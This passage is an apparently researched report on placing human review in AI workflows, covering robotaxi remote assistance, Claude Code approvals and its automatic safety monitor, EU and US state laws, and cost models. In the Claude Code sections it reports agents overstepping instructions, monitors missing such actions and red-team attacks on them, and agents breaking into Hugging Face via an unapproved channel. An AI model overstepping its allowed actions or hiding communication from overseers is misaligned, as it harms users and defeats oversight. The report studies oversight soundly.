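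A person who joins late depends on how the system presents the problem. A yes-or-no question is quick to answer, but it does not show the worker why the car stopped or what will happen next. The car could also send a few seconds of video from before the stop, its own best guess, and the action it will take after each answer. Because a wrong "no" endangers children, while a wrong "yes" delays the car by a minute, the operator could have a second worker confirm any "no" before the car moves. The clinic's doctor would also have too little information if a stopped renewal arrived with only the date of an old potassium test.

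### When many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission that the cars wait until a worker handles the request. Some signals had failed by noon without causing the cars notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed the usual volume and replies slowed.

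The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo (2025), but the backlog delayed some replies and added to the congestion. Koopman called it an "operational management failure" and saw no sign that the cars' software had failed. According to an analysis from Stanford CIS, some stuck robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing them could mean moving particular cars first. That is hard to arrange when the system handles each car separately.

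A rise in demand can make a queue grow this quickly. Suppose ten remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, a car waits a few seconds at most. If a power cut doubles the requests to 30 a minute, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait 15 minutes.

The clinic's plan for 30 escalated cases a day has the same weakness, because it assumes that cases arise separately. If the laboratory's link to the clinic failed overnight and recent results disappeared from the records, the rule about old potassium tests would stop every ramipril renewal the next morning. A doctor who opened them one by one would spend the day on a single computer fault. The software should group requests with the same cause so that one person can resolve it once, and should alert a manager when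 the queue grows faster than staff can clear it.

The blackout also shows that stopping is safe only in some places. Several companies told Markey's office that a car that loses contact is often designed to reach a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling off the road. A car stopped at a busy junction blocks traffic, possibly including an ambulance. Holding a prescription also becomes dangerous, but more slowly, once the patient's tablets run out. The clinic can make the wait safer by supplying a few days' tablets while the doctor decides, provided those tablets are safe to take.

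Driving leaves less time to intervene than medicine does, and a collision cannot be undone, but feedback usually comes sooner because a crash or a blocked street is obvious at once. Near misses are easier to overlook. In Austin, the school district reported the incidents to the authorities, and the bus had cameras that record vehicles passing it. A clinic has no such outside observer unless it arranges one, perhaps by asking pharmacists to report doubtful renewals.

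### Approving every command or stepping in when needed

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, have supervised it in two ways. For most of its history, it has by default asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users could instead let it work without asking and interrupt when they saw a problem, which is a form of live supervision.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people shift from the first method to the second as they gain experience. A turn here runs from the user's instruction until the agent stops.

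| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | Around 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring, in which experienced users stop checking each action and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures do not show that these users catch more mistakes. An agent that needs no permission can do more in one turn, so there is more to interrupt. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. In 32% of them, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who reach 750 sessions and those who gave up after ten may also have differed from the start.

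The agent also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

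### How well people check permission requests

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because most commands are harmless, just as most of the bank's flagged payments are honest. Anthropic had to plant dangerous requests to find out whether people were reading them.

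It hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew to be a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks each action and blocks the risky ones. It blocked 937, or 89%. The published counts imply the full breakdown:

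| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed (right-hand column), testers refused six, or about 5%. Requiring approval from both auto mode and a tester would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. Testers were even less likely to catch a dangerous command when the automatic check had missed it, perhaps because those commands looked more innocent.

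Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Repetition probably explains much of this decline, which is consistent with studies of automation bias.

The catch rate among working developers could be quite different. The testers worked on code that was not theirs, in a test environment where a mistake would not have harmed them. A developer who could lose a week's work might read more carefully. On the other hand, developers see such requests day after day, and 62% of users had at some point turned the checks off or told the tool not to ask again about shell commands. Anthropic ran the study while preparing to make auto mode the default, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

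Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety software flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so differences in the users or their work could explain some of the gap.

Auto mode also misses actions it should block. It works in two stages, and the second reconsiders whatever the first has flagged. The second stage cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary traffic. But in an earlier test on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. Apollo Research, an AI safety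 company working with Anthropic, later attacked the system with invented examples. After Anthropic strengthened the system, the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo did not test human reviewers.

If the agent is blocked three times in a row or twenty times in a session, auto mode returns approval to the user. The user then sees a few requests from a session that has already gone wrong, rather than hundreds from sessions where usually nothing has.

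### Plans, hand-offs and hidden messages

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some rejections must reflect taste, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors. But developers have opinions about plans, and a plan arrives only once, before the work begins. Reviewing it still can't reveal a wrong value in a later command, as Zhu and Cai pointed out. It would be sensible for a person to approve the plan and the few steps that nobody can undo, and for an automatic check to cover the rest.

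Work that passes between agents needs checks of its own. When Claude Code's main agent delegates a task, the second agent receives the instruction as if the user had written it, so every step it takes looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs its automatic check when the main agent hands the work over, while it is still possible to see whether the user asked for it. Another check reviews the second agent's actions before the results go back, in case something the agent read misled it, but this check can only add a warning. The equivalent in the clinic would be to compare the patient's original request with the instruction the orchestrator gives the drafting agent.

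Checks at planned hand-offs miss some activity between agents. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents communicated through a channel their developers had not approved, and a review of their final outputs would not have revealed this.

Errors are easier to catch and undo in software than in the other settings. Developers can usually restore an earlier version of their code, and tests often expose a fault within minutes, though a security flaw can stay hidden for months. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions its models took through its public programming interface were irreversible. Developers can therefore let an agent run and interrupt it when necessary. In the clinic, every successful prescription renewal ends with an order for a drug that the patient may take the same evening, and the harm may take weeks to appear. Even for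 software, Anthropic recommends that people review an agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

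## What law and professional rules require of the reviewer

Developers can choose where to check a software agent's work, but in some other fields the law limits that choice. Some rules require a person to make the decision, while others only require that a person be able to intervene. If a doctor had to decide every renewal at the clinic, all 220 of the day's requests would need a doctor's final sign-off. If a doctor only had to be able to intervene, the clinic could comply by letting the doctor open, cancel or pause any order, even if 190 orders went out unread. This second kind of rule leaves room for escalation or adjudication.

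### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act mostly requires that people be able to intervene. Its rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes credit scoring and many medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system "in a safe state". At the clinic, a cancel button would be of little use if the drafting agent could already have sent the order to the pharmacy.

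Article 14 also requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely on the system too much, a tendency called automation bias. Awareness alone is a weak remedy. In the trial in Pakistan, flawed advice lowered the scores of physicians who had all trained in evaluating AI output. Article 14 does not require developers to show that reviewers catch errors.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each checker catches 70% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3), compared with 30% for one checker. But if each wrongly rejects 5% of true matches, the pair rejects almost 10%. Separate verification matters because the benefit shrinks if the second checker copies the first one's verdict.

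EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A false match in those settings could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending regulation, described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, the start date for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring and biometrics moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

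### Software whose reasoning a clinician can review

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software from Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation as a medical device if it advises clinicians and, among other conditions, lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations. FDA guidance quoted in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* emphasises giving clinicians patient-specific information so that they can review that basis and apply their own judgement.

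Software can meet this condition even if clinicians do not use the opportunity it gives them. The condition is also harder to meet usefully when several agents contribute, because a doctor who reviewed the drafting agent's reason for renewing ramipril would not see the message that the intake agent had misread.

### Complaints about bulk denials

Health insurance has the clearest examples of laws that require a person to decide. An insurer can refuse to pay for care it considers medically unnecessary, either before treatment, when a doctor requests "prior authorization", or afterwards, when the claim arrives. Insurers denied about a quarter of claims in California in 2024, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). In an American Medical Association (AMA) survey reported by Physicians Practice (2026), 61% of physicians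 were concerned that AI was leading to more denials. The survey doesn't show how many denials AI caused.

In the best-known complaint about bulk approval, ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged the requests because the test did not match an approved diagnosis. Cigna disputed the account, saying that the software was a simple tool for speeding up payment of routine claims and did not use AI. It also said that the review did not deny anyone care because it happened after treatment, but a refusal could still leave a patient with the bill.

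Making 300,000 decisions takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 10,000 hours at two minutes each, or about 29 doctors working full time for the two months. An insurer that has to put a doctor's name on every denial therefore has a strong financial reason to keep each review short.

In *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, Knight describes a similar routine with AI. The software queues thousands of recommendations a day. Reviewers concentrate on the complex ones and approve the rest as a batch after checking for irregularities. Knight wrote the article for CureIS Healthcare, which has a commercial interest in the subject, and the article gives no figures for any named insurer. In practice, this is escalation, except that reviewers also sign off on the cases that nobody escalated.

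### What California's SB 1120 requires

California's SB 1120, known as the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), an AI, algorithm "or other software tool" may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do that. The law covers reviews before, during and after treatment. It could therefore still apply to a system that is not AI or that is used for reviews after treatment, the two points Cigna made in its main replies about its own tool.

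The law treats approvals and denials differently. An insurer's staff who are not clinicians may approve a request, and the explicit ban on decisions by software covers only denials, delays and modifications. An insurer therefore seems free to let AI agents approve simple requests, although another sentence in the law reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians.

Suppose an insurer's agents assess 1,000 requests and recommend approving 850 and denying 150. The law places human oversight of denials at final sign-off, however accurate the agents are, so a clinician must decide all 150. The insurer could not send the clinician only the 30 denials with the lowest confidence scores, or only those on which two agents disagreed, even if a trial had shown that this caught more errors per hour.

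One reason for fixing it is that the two mistakes affect different people. The insurer pays for a scan that the agents wrongly approve, so it has every reason to look for the error, but a patient who is wrongly denied one may go without and has to know how to appeal. Josh Becker, the state senator behind the law, gave a different reason. He argued that an algorithm cannot fully understand a patient's history or needs, according to The Almanac's *Becker bill targets use of AI in denying health claims* (2024). His argument would justify human review even when the agents perform well on average, because an individual patient's case may be unusual.

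SB 1120 also requires the clinician to consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. The law does not specify whether the clinician must read the record or may rely on an agent's summary of it. If the summary omitted an earlier failed treatment, a clinician who relied on it could approve a denial that the full record contradicts.

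The law sets deadlines for decisions but no minimum time for a review. An insurer has at most five business days for an ordinary request and 72 hours for an urgent one. Reviewing the 150 denials would take 25 hours at ten minutes each or 75 minutes at 30 seconds each, and either pace would meet the deadlines. A very short review might still break the duty to consider the patient's history, but somebody would have to prove it. State inspectors may audit the tool, and the director of the department that regulates health plans can fine a plan that breaks the rules.

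When an insurer denies a request in writing, it must give the treating doctor the reasons, along with the name and direct telephone number of the clinician responsible. Unlike a deadline, this gives the treating doctor a way to challenge a careless review.

### What Arizona's HB 2175 requires

Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025), which took effect after 30 June 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to "individually review" each denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source.

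The Arizona Medical Association's *Physicians Celebrate New Law to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, Medical Claims* presents the law as a ban on AI as the final decision-maker. The law has that effect, but the enacted text never mentions AI. An earlier House version began with a flat ban on using AI to deny claims. The final wording is broader because it also covers recommendations from a contractor, a nurse or a simple rule-based program, so an insurer cannot avoid the law by arguing that its software is not AI. However, it is also weaker than the House version, because the director may rely heavily on an AI's recommendation as long as it is not the only basis for the decision.

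"Individually" seems to bar the director from approving 50 denials with one click, but the director could still approve them one by one within a minute. The law sets no minimum review time and lists no evidence that the director must read. It also has the director review a denial that a person or system has already proposed, which is the arrangement most exposed to automation bias.

Arizona no longer requires the director to sign written denials of prior authorization, according to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*. Insurers must still keep internal records of which director was responsible, so a regulator can identify them. Unlike in California, the treating doctor doesn't automatically receive the director's name.

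Eight more states passed laws in 2026 that limit insurers' ability to deny or reduce cover based solely on AI or automated systems, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026).

### Four conditions for meaningful oversight

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argue in a commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* that involving a clinician is not enough. They set four conditions for effective oversight, summarised in Duke Health's *Comment*: the clinician needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations, and the practical ability to intervene. The table compares the three laws with these conditions and adds the evidence about the case.

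| Condition | Article 14 | SB 1120 | HB 2175 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Overseers can understand its capacities and limits | Competence in the clinical issues, but not in the software | Not mentioned |
| Time | Not mentioned | Deadlines, but no minimum | Not mentioned |
| Authority | Overseers can disregard or reverse the output | Only a clinician may deny | The director must judge independently |
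| Practical ability to intervene | Overseers can interrupt the system | The clinician decides before any denial | The director reviews before any denial |
| Evidence about the case | Overseers can interpret the output | The provider's recommendation, history and circumstances | More than another source's recommendation |

All three laws give reviewers the authority to refuse, at least on paper, but none guarantees them time. Legislators may have avoided setting a minimum because the right amount varies. A reviewer might need ten seconds to see that a claim is a duplicate and an hour to judge an unusual cancer treatment. A fixed minimum could also lead reviewers to leave a case open until the required time had passed. A regulator could instead require insurers to report the distribution of review times and plant some wrong denials in the queue. If directors spent four seconds on each case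 and approved most of the planted errors, their formal power to refuse would do little to prevent wrong denials.

Authority can also be weaker in practice than in law. A director may be legally free to refuse any recommendation, but has a reason not to if their bonus depends on how many cases they clear. The commentary recommends building the four conditions into procurement, deployment and monitoring so that oversight does not depend on one person's vigilance.

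Some critics doubt that clinicians can provide this oversight. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's really in the loop?* that it works more as "symbolic reassurance" than as protection, partly because clinicians' working conditions prevent them from questioning the output properly. The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II, in an article summarised by The Regulatory Review, argues that most clinicians lack the time or expertise to evaluate medical AI. For now, he would give them narrow, clearly defined roles. In the longer term, he wants regulators to test AI systems with minimal clinician oversight and have experts audit random samples once the systems are in use.

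Price's proposal would suit clinics with few specialists, where a rule requiring expert sign-off may mean patients get no service. But random audits would leave most errors uncorrected, and an insurer that used them in place of individual review of denials would break the California and Arizona laws.

### The American Medical Association's framework for agents

On 13 October 2026, the AMA published a non-binding framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. Its central principle, as Kallur summarises it in the *National Law Review*, is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Providers should ask what function the AI performs, what evidence supports it, what happens if it fails, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is accountable. They should revisit the questions about evidence and authority as results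 come in.

A clinic would follow this principle if it reduced review separately for each group of drugs and restored review when the underlying model changed. Utah's staged agreement with Doctronic takes a similar approach.

This approach differs from the denial laws, under which an insurer cannot remove the clinician however well the AI performs. It is also in tension with the policy the AMA's delegates voted for four months earlier, that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. The two are compatible if "authority" means permission to carry out narrow tasks under a physician's general supervision, but a company seeking to remove sign-off could read the October framework more broadly.

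The framework would hold each participant responsible according to their authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. Suppose the woman who takes ramipril every other day is harmed because the order assumed a daily dose. If the doctor had the patient's message on the screen and ten minutes to read it, the doctor would bear much of the responsibility. If the screen showed only "stable on 5 mg daily" and the clinic allowed two minutes, more of it would fall on the clinic and whoever designed the summary.

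### Whom the public blames

Two experiments suggest that people distinguish between a physician who takes part in a decision and one who is merely present. Choi, Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, asked participants to react to a case in which a patient was harmed. In the first experiment, 299 participants rated the hospital's responsibility at an average of 5.80 when AI acted alone, 5.10 when a physician worked with AI, and 4.67 when a physician acted alone. They also said they were most likely to complain or take legal action when AI acted alone, and least likely when a physician did.

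The second experiment, with 602 people, separated three kinds of collaboration. Higher numbers mean a stronger reaction against the hospital.

| Who handled the case | Responsibility | Complaint | Legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Autonomous collaboration | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| Sequential collaboration | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Interactive collaboration | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
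| Physician alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Only interactive collaboration significantly reduced blame and complaints compared with AI alone. Its reduction in legal action was not statistically significant (p = 0.068), so the University of Cambridge's summary, which groups the three reactions together, is slightly too strong. Sequential collaboration did not significantly change any of the three. If sequential collaboration resembles final sign-off, as its name suggests, adding a physician at the end may do little to protect a hospital's reputation.

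The participants, mostly people in the UK, reported their reactions to described events, and a real patient or jury might respond differently. The experiments measured how much people blamed the hospital, so they do not show whether the public would shift blame to the physician who signed. They also do not show that interactive collaboration makes care safer, since a hospital could make its physicians look more involved without improving any decisions.

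### Does a named signatory improve care?

A named reviewer has reason to read carefully because they have a licence and a reputation to protect. Naming the reviewer also gives others someone to question, which an anonymous batch approval does not. A treating doctor in California can phone the clinician who refused a scan and explain what the record left out, and that call might correct the decision even if the original review was poor.

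The opposing argument is that a signature mainly moves the cost of a mistake from the organisations that could have prevented it to a person who could not. Contracts can do the same. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the AMA's liability framework of October 2026 divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and targets vendors' indemnification clauses. These clauses can make a hospital cover a vendor's losses from a lawsuit even when the software was at fault, which gives the vendor less reason to spend money on fixing it.

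No study described here compares reviewers who must sign with otherwise identical reviewers who need not, so the effect of requiring a signature is unknown. The trials of automation bias suggest that it depends on whether the reviewer has the evidence needed to catch an error. Having to sign cannot help a doctor notice a missing blood test if the screen doesn't indicate that one is due, but it may help when the evidence is available and the doctor is tempted to skip it.

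Insurers' logs can have the same gap as the clinic's record of who clicked "approve". Knight argues that few insurers can reproduce the data, rules and recommendation behind a past denial. The person whose name is on the decision is then the easiest to blame, even if they could not have spotted the error.

NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that AMA delegates voted on 9 November 2026 to seek liability protection for physicians who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its recommendation. The delegates also want vendors, manufacturers or distributors to be liable when a defective product harms a patient. The AMA represents physicians, so it has an interest in both legal changes.

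Legal protection for doctors who refuse AI advice would make it easier for them to reject bad advice when an employer pressures them to follow it. But in Wu and colleagues' trial, doctors often lost accuracy by rejecting good advice, and protecting every refusal would cover those mistakes too. A narrower law could protect doctors who record a clinical reason for refusing, such as a recent potassium result that the agents did not have.

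## Calculating what each placement is worth

If the law doesn't specify where review must happen, a clinic or bank can compare placements by how much harm each one prevents and how much reviewer time it takes. A reviewer may correct an output, make it worse or leave it unchanged, and the review takes time in all three cases.

### When a review pays

Let p be the chance that an output is wrong. If it is wrong, the reviewer corrects it with probability h, the catch rate, and avoids harm L. The expected benefit of the review is therefore p·h·L. If the output is right, which has probability 1 − p, the reviewer makes it wrong with probability f, the wrong-override rate, and causes harm M. The expected damage is (1 − p)·f·M. The review also has a cost c, which covers the reviewer's time and any harm from the delay. It pays when

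p·h·L > (1 − p)·f·M + c

Solving for p gives the error rate above which a person should look at the case:

p > (f·M + c) / (h·L + f·M)

Suppose one unit of harm is equivalent to 100 minutes of a doctor's time, so a ten-minute review counts as 0.1 units. The doctor catches 80% of errors and spoils 3% of correct outputs. If a mistake with a heart drug does 10 units of harm, whether an agent or the doctor makes it, review is worthwhile when the chance of error is above (0.3 + 0.1) / (8 + 0.3), or 4.8%. If a mistake with a skin cream does one unit of harm, the threshold is 0.13 / 0.83, or 15.7%. If both renewals have a 10% chance of error, the doctor should review the one for the heart drug but not the one for the skin cream.

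Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a closely related rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. The paper is theoretical and tests no system. Its rule uses a single figure for the chance that an item is still wrong after review, which combines errors the reviewer missed with errors the reviewer introduced. The two rules agree when M equals L. Keeping h and f separate shows that as agents improve, the reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil.

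The catch rate also depends on how long the reviewer looks. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which a reviewer who reads for V minutes finds an error with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error when one exists. If κ is five minutes, Lijo's illustrative value, a reviewer catches 33% of errors in two minutes and 86% in ten.

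Lijo's model also gives a minimum error rate for checking to be worthwhile. If an error that gets through loses 600 minutes and repairing one beforehand takes 10, that rate is 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above it, the best checking time rises slowly, from under a minute at a 1% error rate to about 12 minutes at 10%. The reviewer in this model never spoils a correct output, so the minimum would be higher for a real reviewer.

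### A thousand invented cases

The next example applies the rule to whole placements, using invented inputs. Agents handle 1,000 cases, of which 150 are high-risk. They make 25 errors in the high-risk cases and 25 in the low-risk cases. An error causes 10 units of harm in a high-risk case and 1 unit in a low-risk case, so the total harm without review is 275 units. A wrong override causes as much harm as an error in the same group.

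Under final sign-off, the reviewer reads everything, catches 40% of errors and spoils 1% of correct outputs. Under the other placements, the reviewer has fewer cases and more time, catches 80% of errors and spoils 3% of correct outputs. Adjudication sends the reviewer the 120 cases on which the agents disagree. Of these, 30 are high-risk and 90 are low-risk, with 15 wrong in each group. Escalation sends only the high-risk cases, all 150 of them.

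| Placement | Cases read | Errors caught | Correct outputs spoiled | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 275 |
| Final sign-off | 1,000 | 20 | 9.5 | 185.75 |
| Adjudication | 120 | 24 | 2.7 | 149.75 |
| Escalation | 150 | 20 | 3.75 | 112.5 |
| Escalation and adjudication | 240 | 32 | 6 | 102.75 |

The fractions are averages over many such batches. Under escalation, the reviewer misses 5 of the 25 high-risk errors (50 units) and spoils 3.75 of the 125 correct high-risk outputs (37.5 units), and nobody sees the 25 low-risk errors (25 units), for a total of 112.5 units.

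Adjudication catches more errors than escalation but leaves more harm, because half of the errors it catches are in low-risk cases. Sign-off catches as many errors as escalation, but only half of them are in high-risk cases. Most of the sign-off reviewer's reading achieves almost nothing. The reviewer spends about 28 hours on the 850 low-risk cases, at two minutes each. In those cases, the reviewer corrects 10 errors and creates 8.25, which reduces harm by only 1.75 units.

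If the agents made half as many low-risk errors, the same reviewer would correct 5 and create more than 8. Reading those cases would then do harm even if the reviewer's time were free.

### Assumptions that change the ranking

Sign-off does badly here mainly because it is assumed to catch only 40% of errors. If its reviewer also caught 80% of errors and wrongly overrode 3% of correct outputs, the remaining harm would be 117.25, close to escalation's 112.5. With the wrong-override rate held at 1%, sign-off leaves less harm than escalation once its catch rate passes about 67%. A clinic therefore cannot tell which placement is safer just from how many cases each one sends to the doctor.

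The wrong-override rate matters most for escalation, because its reviewer handles 125 correct high-risk outputs and each wrong override adds 10 units of harm. If the rate rose from 3% to 7% under both escalation and adjudication, adjudication would leave slightly less harm. Above 16%, escalation would leave more harm than no review. But a doctor's usual mistake may be to hold a good order for a few days, which could do far less harm than releasing a bad one. If a wrong override did a tenth as much harm as an error, escalation would leave 78.75 units instead of 112.5.

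The example also assumes that the escalation rule finds every high-risk case. This is realistic if "high-risk" is defined by a list of drugs, but not if it depends on a patient's circumstances. Suppose the rule misses 5 of the 25 high-risk errors but still sends the reviewer the same correct outputs. Each missed error adds 8 units of harm on average, because the reviewer would have had an 80% chance of catching it, so the remaining harm rises to 152.5 units. Adjudication is then slightly better. If the rule misses ten, even sign-off is better.

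The value of adjudication depends on how many errors the agents share. In the main example, 10 of the 25 errors in each risk group cause no disagreement. The table varies that number while keeping the number of correct outputs that reach the reviewer constant.

| Shared errors in each group | Adjudication | Escalation | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 105.75 | 112.5 | 98.75 |
| 10 | 149.75 | 112.5 | 102.75 |
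| 15 | 193.75 | 112.5 | 106.75 |
| 20 | 237.75 | 112.5 | 110.75 |

With 15 shared errors in each group, adjudication leaves more harm than sign-off. The combined placement is much less sensitive to the number of shared errors, because a person reads every high-risk case whether or not the agents agree.

Accuracy alone is not enough to predict how many cases a person will have to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two agent systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, the first needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the second 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews in a batch of 1,000. The second system was probably better at identifying the cases it got wrong.

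### Combining placements

Adding adjudication to escalation reduces the remaining harm by only 9.75 units, although adjudication alone prevents 125.25. Thirty of the 120 disagreements are high-risk cases that the reviewer already sees. The other 90 are low-risk, and reviewing one prevents about 0.108 units of harm on average. That is worth just under 11 minutes of the doctor's time, so a ten-minute review is barely worthwhile.

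A clinic could instead escalate the high-risk cases and have the doctor skim the rest at sign-off. This would leave 110.75 units of harm, only 1.75 less than escalation alone, and the doctor would have to do 850 more readings. A random audit of the low-risk cases would take far less time.

A second route to human review is more valuable when the trigger that sends cases to a person is unreliable. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of US food-benefit payments. It compares reviewing only the cases an AI flags with a combined approach in which unflagged cases can also receive an ordinary review. The main version assumes that the AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags. With the AI's detection rate lowered to 60%, 17 jurisdictions met their error target when only flagged cases were reviewed, compared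 with 25 under the combined approach.

The combined approach was more vulnerable to failed corrections. When detection returned to 80% but 60% of corrections succeeded, it reached 24 jurisdictions. A flagged case gets no later ordinary review, so nobody else catches what its reviewer misses. The clinic's combined placement has the same weakness if the doctor reads each escalated case once and then releases it. The food-benefit figures come from assumptions about a single AI system, so they illustrate how two routes interact but don't measure how well either works.

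### Reviewer time and waiting

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) argues that careful review is possible only if the number of cases multiplied by the time each one needs does not exceed the reviewer time available. Suppose the 1,000 cases arrive over a 40-hour week and the clinic has one reviewer, who spends two minutes on each case under sign-off and ten minutes under the other placements. Escalation and adjudication together produce 240 reviews, which take exactly 40 hours. This meets Naito's limit but would still fail in practice because cases do not arrive at even intervals.

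When cases arrive at random, the queue grows long before the reviewer is fully occupied. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula to people reviewing AI output:

average wait = u / (1 − u) × (1 + v) / 2 × s

Here u is the share of time the reviewer is busy, s is the average review time, and v measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their average). If every review takes the same time, v is 0. The table uses v = 1, which means some reviews are very short and a few are very long. The last column adds review time to the remaining harm, counting 100 minutes as one unit of harm.

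| Placement | Reviewer hours | Average wait before review | Remaining harm plus review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final sign-off | 33.3 | 10 minutes | 205.75 |
| Adjudication | 20 | 10 minutes | 161.75 |
| Escalation | 25 | 17 minutes | 127.5 |
| Escalation and adjudication | 40 | Keeps growing | 126.75 |

Under escalation, for example, the reviewer is busy 62.5% of the time, so the average wait is 0.625 / 0.375 × 10, or about 17 minutes. At 100%, the formula gives no finite wait, because the reviewer never has spare time to clear the backlog that any burst of cases creates.

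A second reviewer sharing the queue would cut the combined placement's average wait to about three minutes. But if the second reviewer had no other work, the 40 extra paid hours would cost 24 units, more than twice the harm that adding adjudication prevents. If the single reviewer hurried instead, and the catch rate fell from 80% to 76%, the combined placement would leave more harm than escalation alone. On these numbers, the clinic should add adjudication only if a second doctor can do other work between cases.

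The cost c in the rule therefore changes with the length of the queue. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) separates it into a fixed cost for each human review and a cost of delay that rises as cases accumulate. At the clinic, a 17-minute wait adds almost nothing to c, but a bank holding a suspicious payment would have to count the delay.

Errors that get past the reviewer can also return as extra work for the same team. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an average of 60 minutes by hand and 51 minutes with AI, including repairs. Yet tasks wait longer with AI, because a few long repairs hold up everything behind them, unless the workload would keep a team working by hand busy more than about 76% of the time. These results come from theory and simulation, without data from real workplaces.

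Some hospitals make this kind of calculation before they launch a tool. In Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*, Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care describes estimating how many more cardiologists the hospital would need if it adopted software that analyses heart scans. The estimate also has to include the work that a review creates, such as taking blood when the clinic's doctor holds 20 renewals until blood tests are done.

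### Busy reviewers and rare errors

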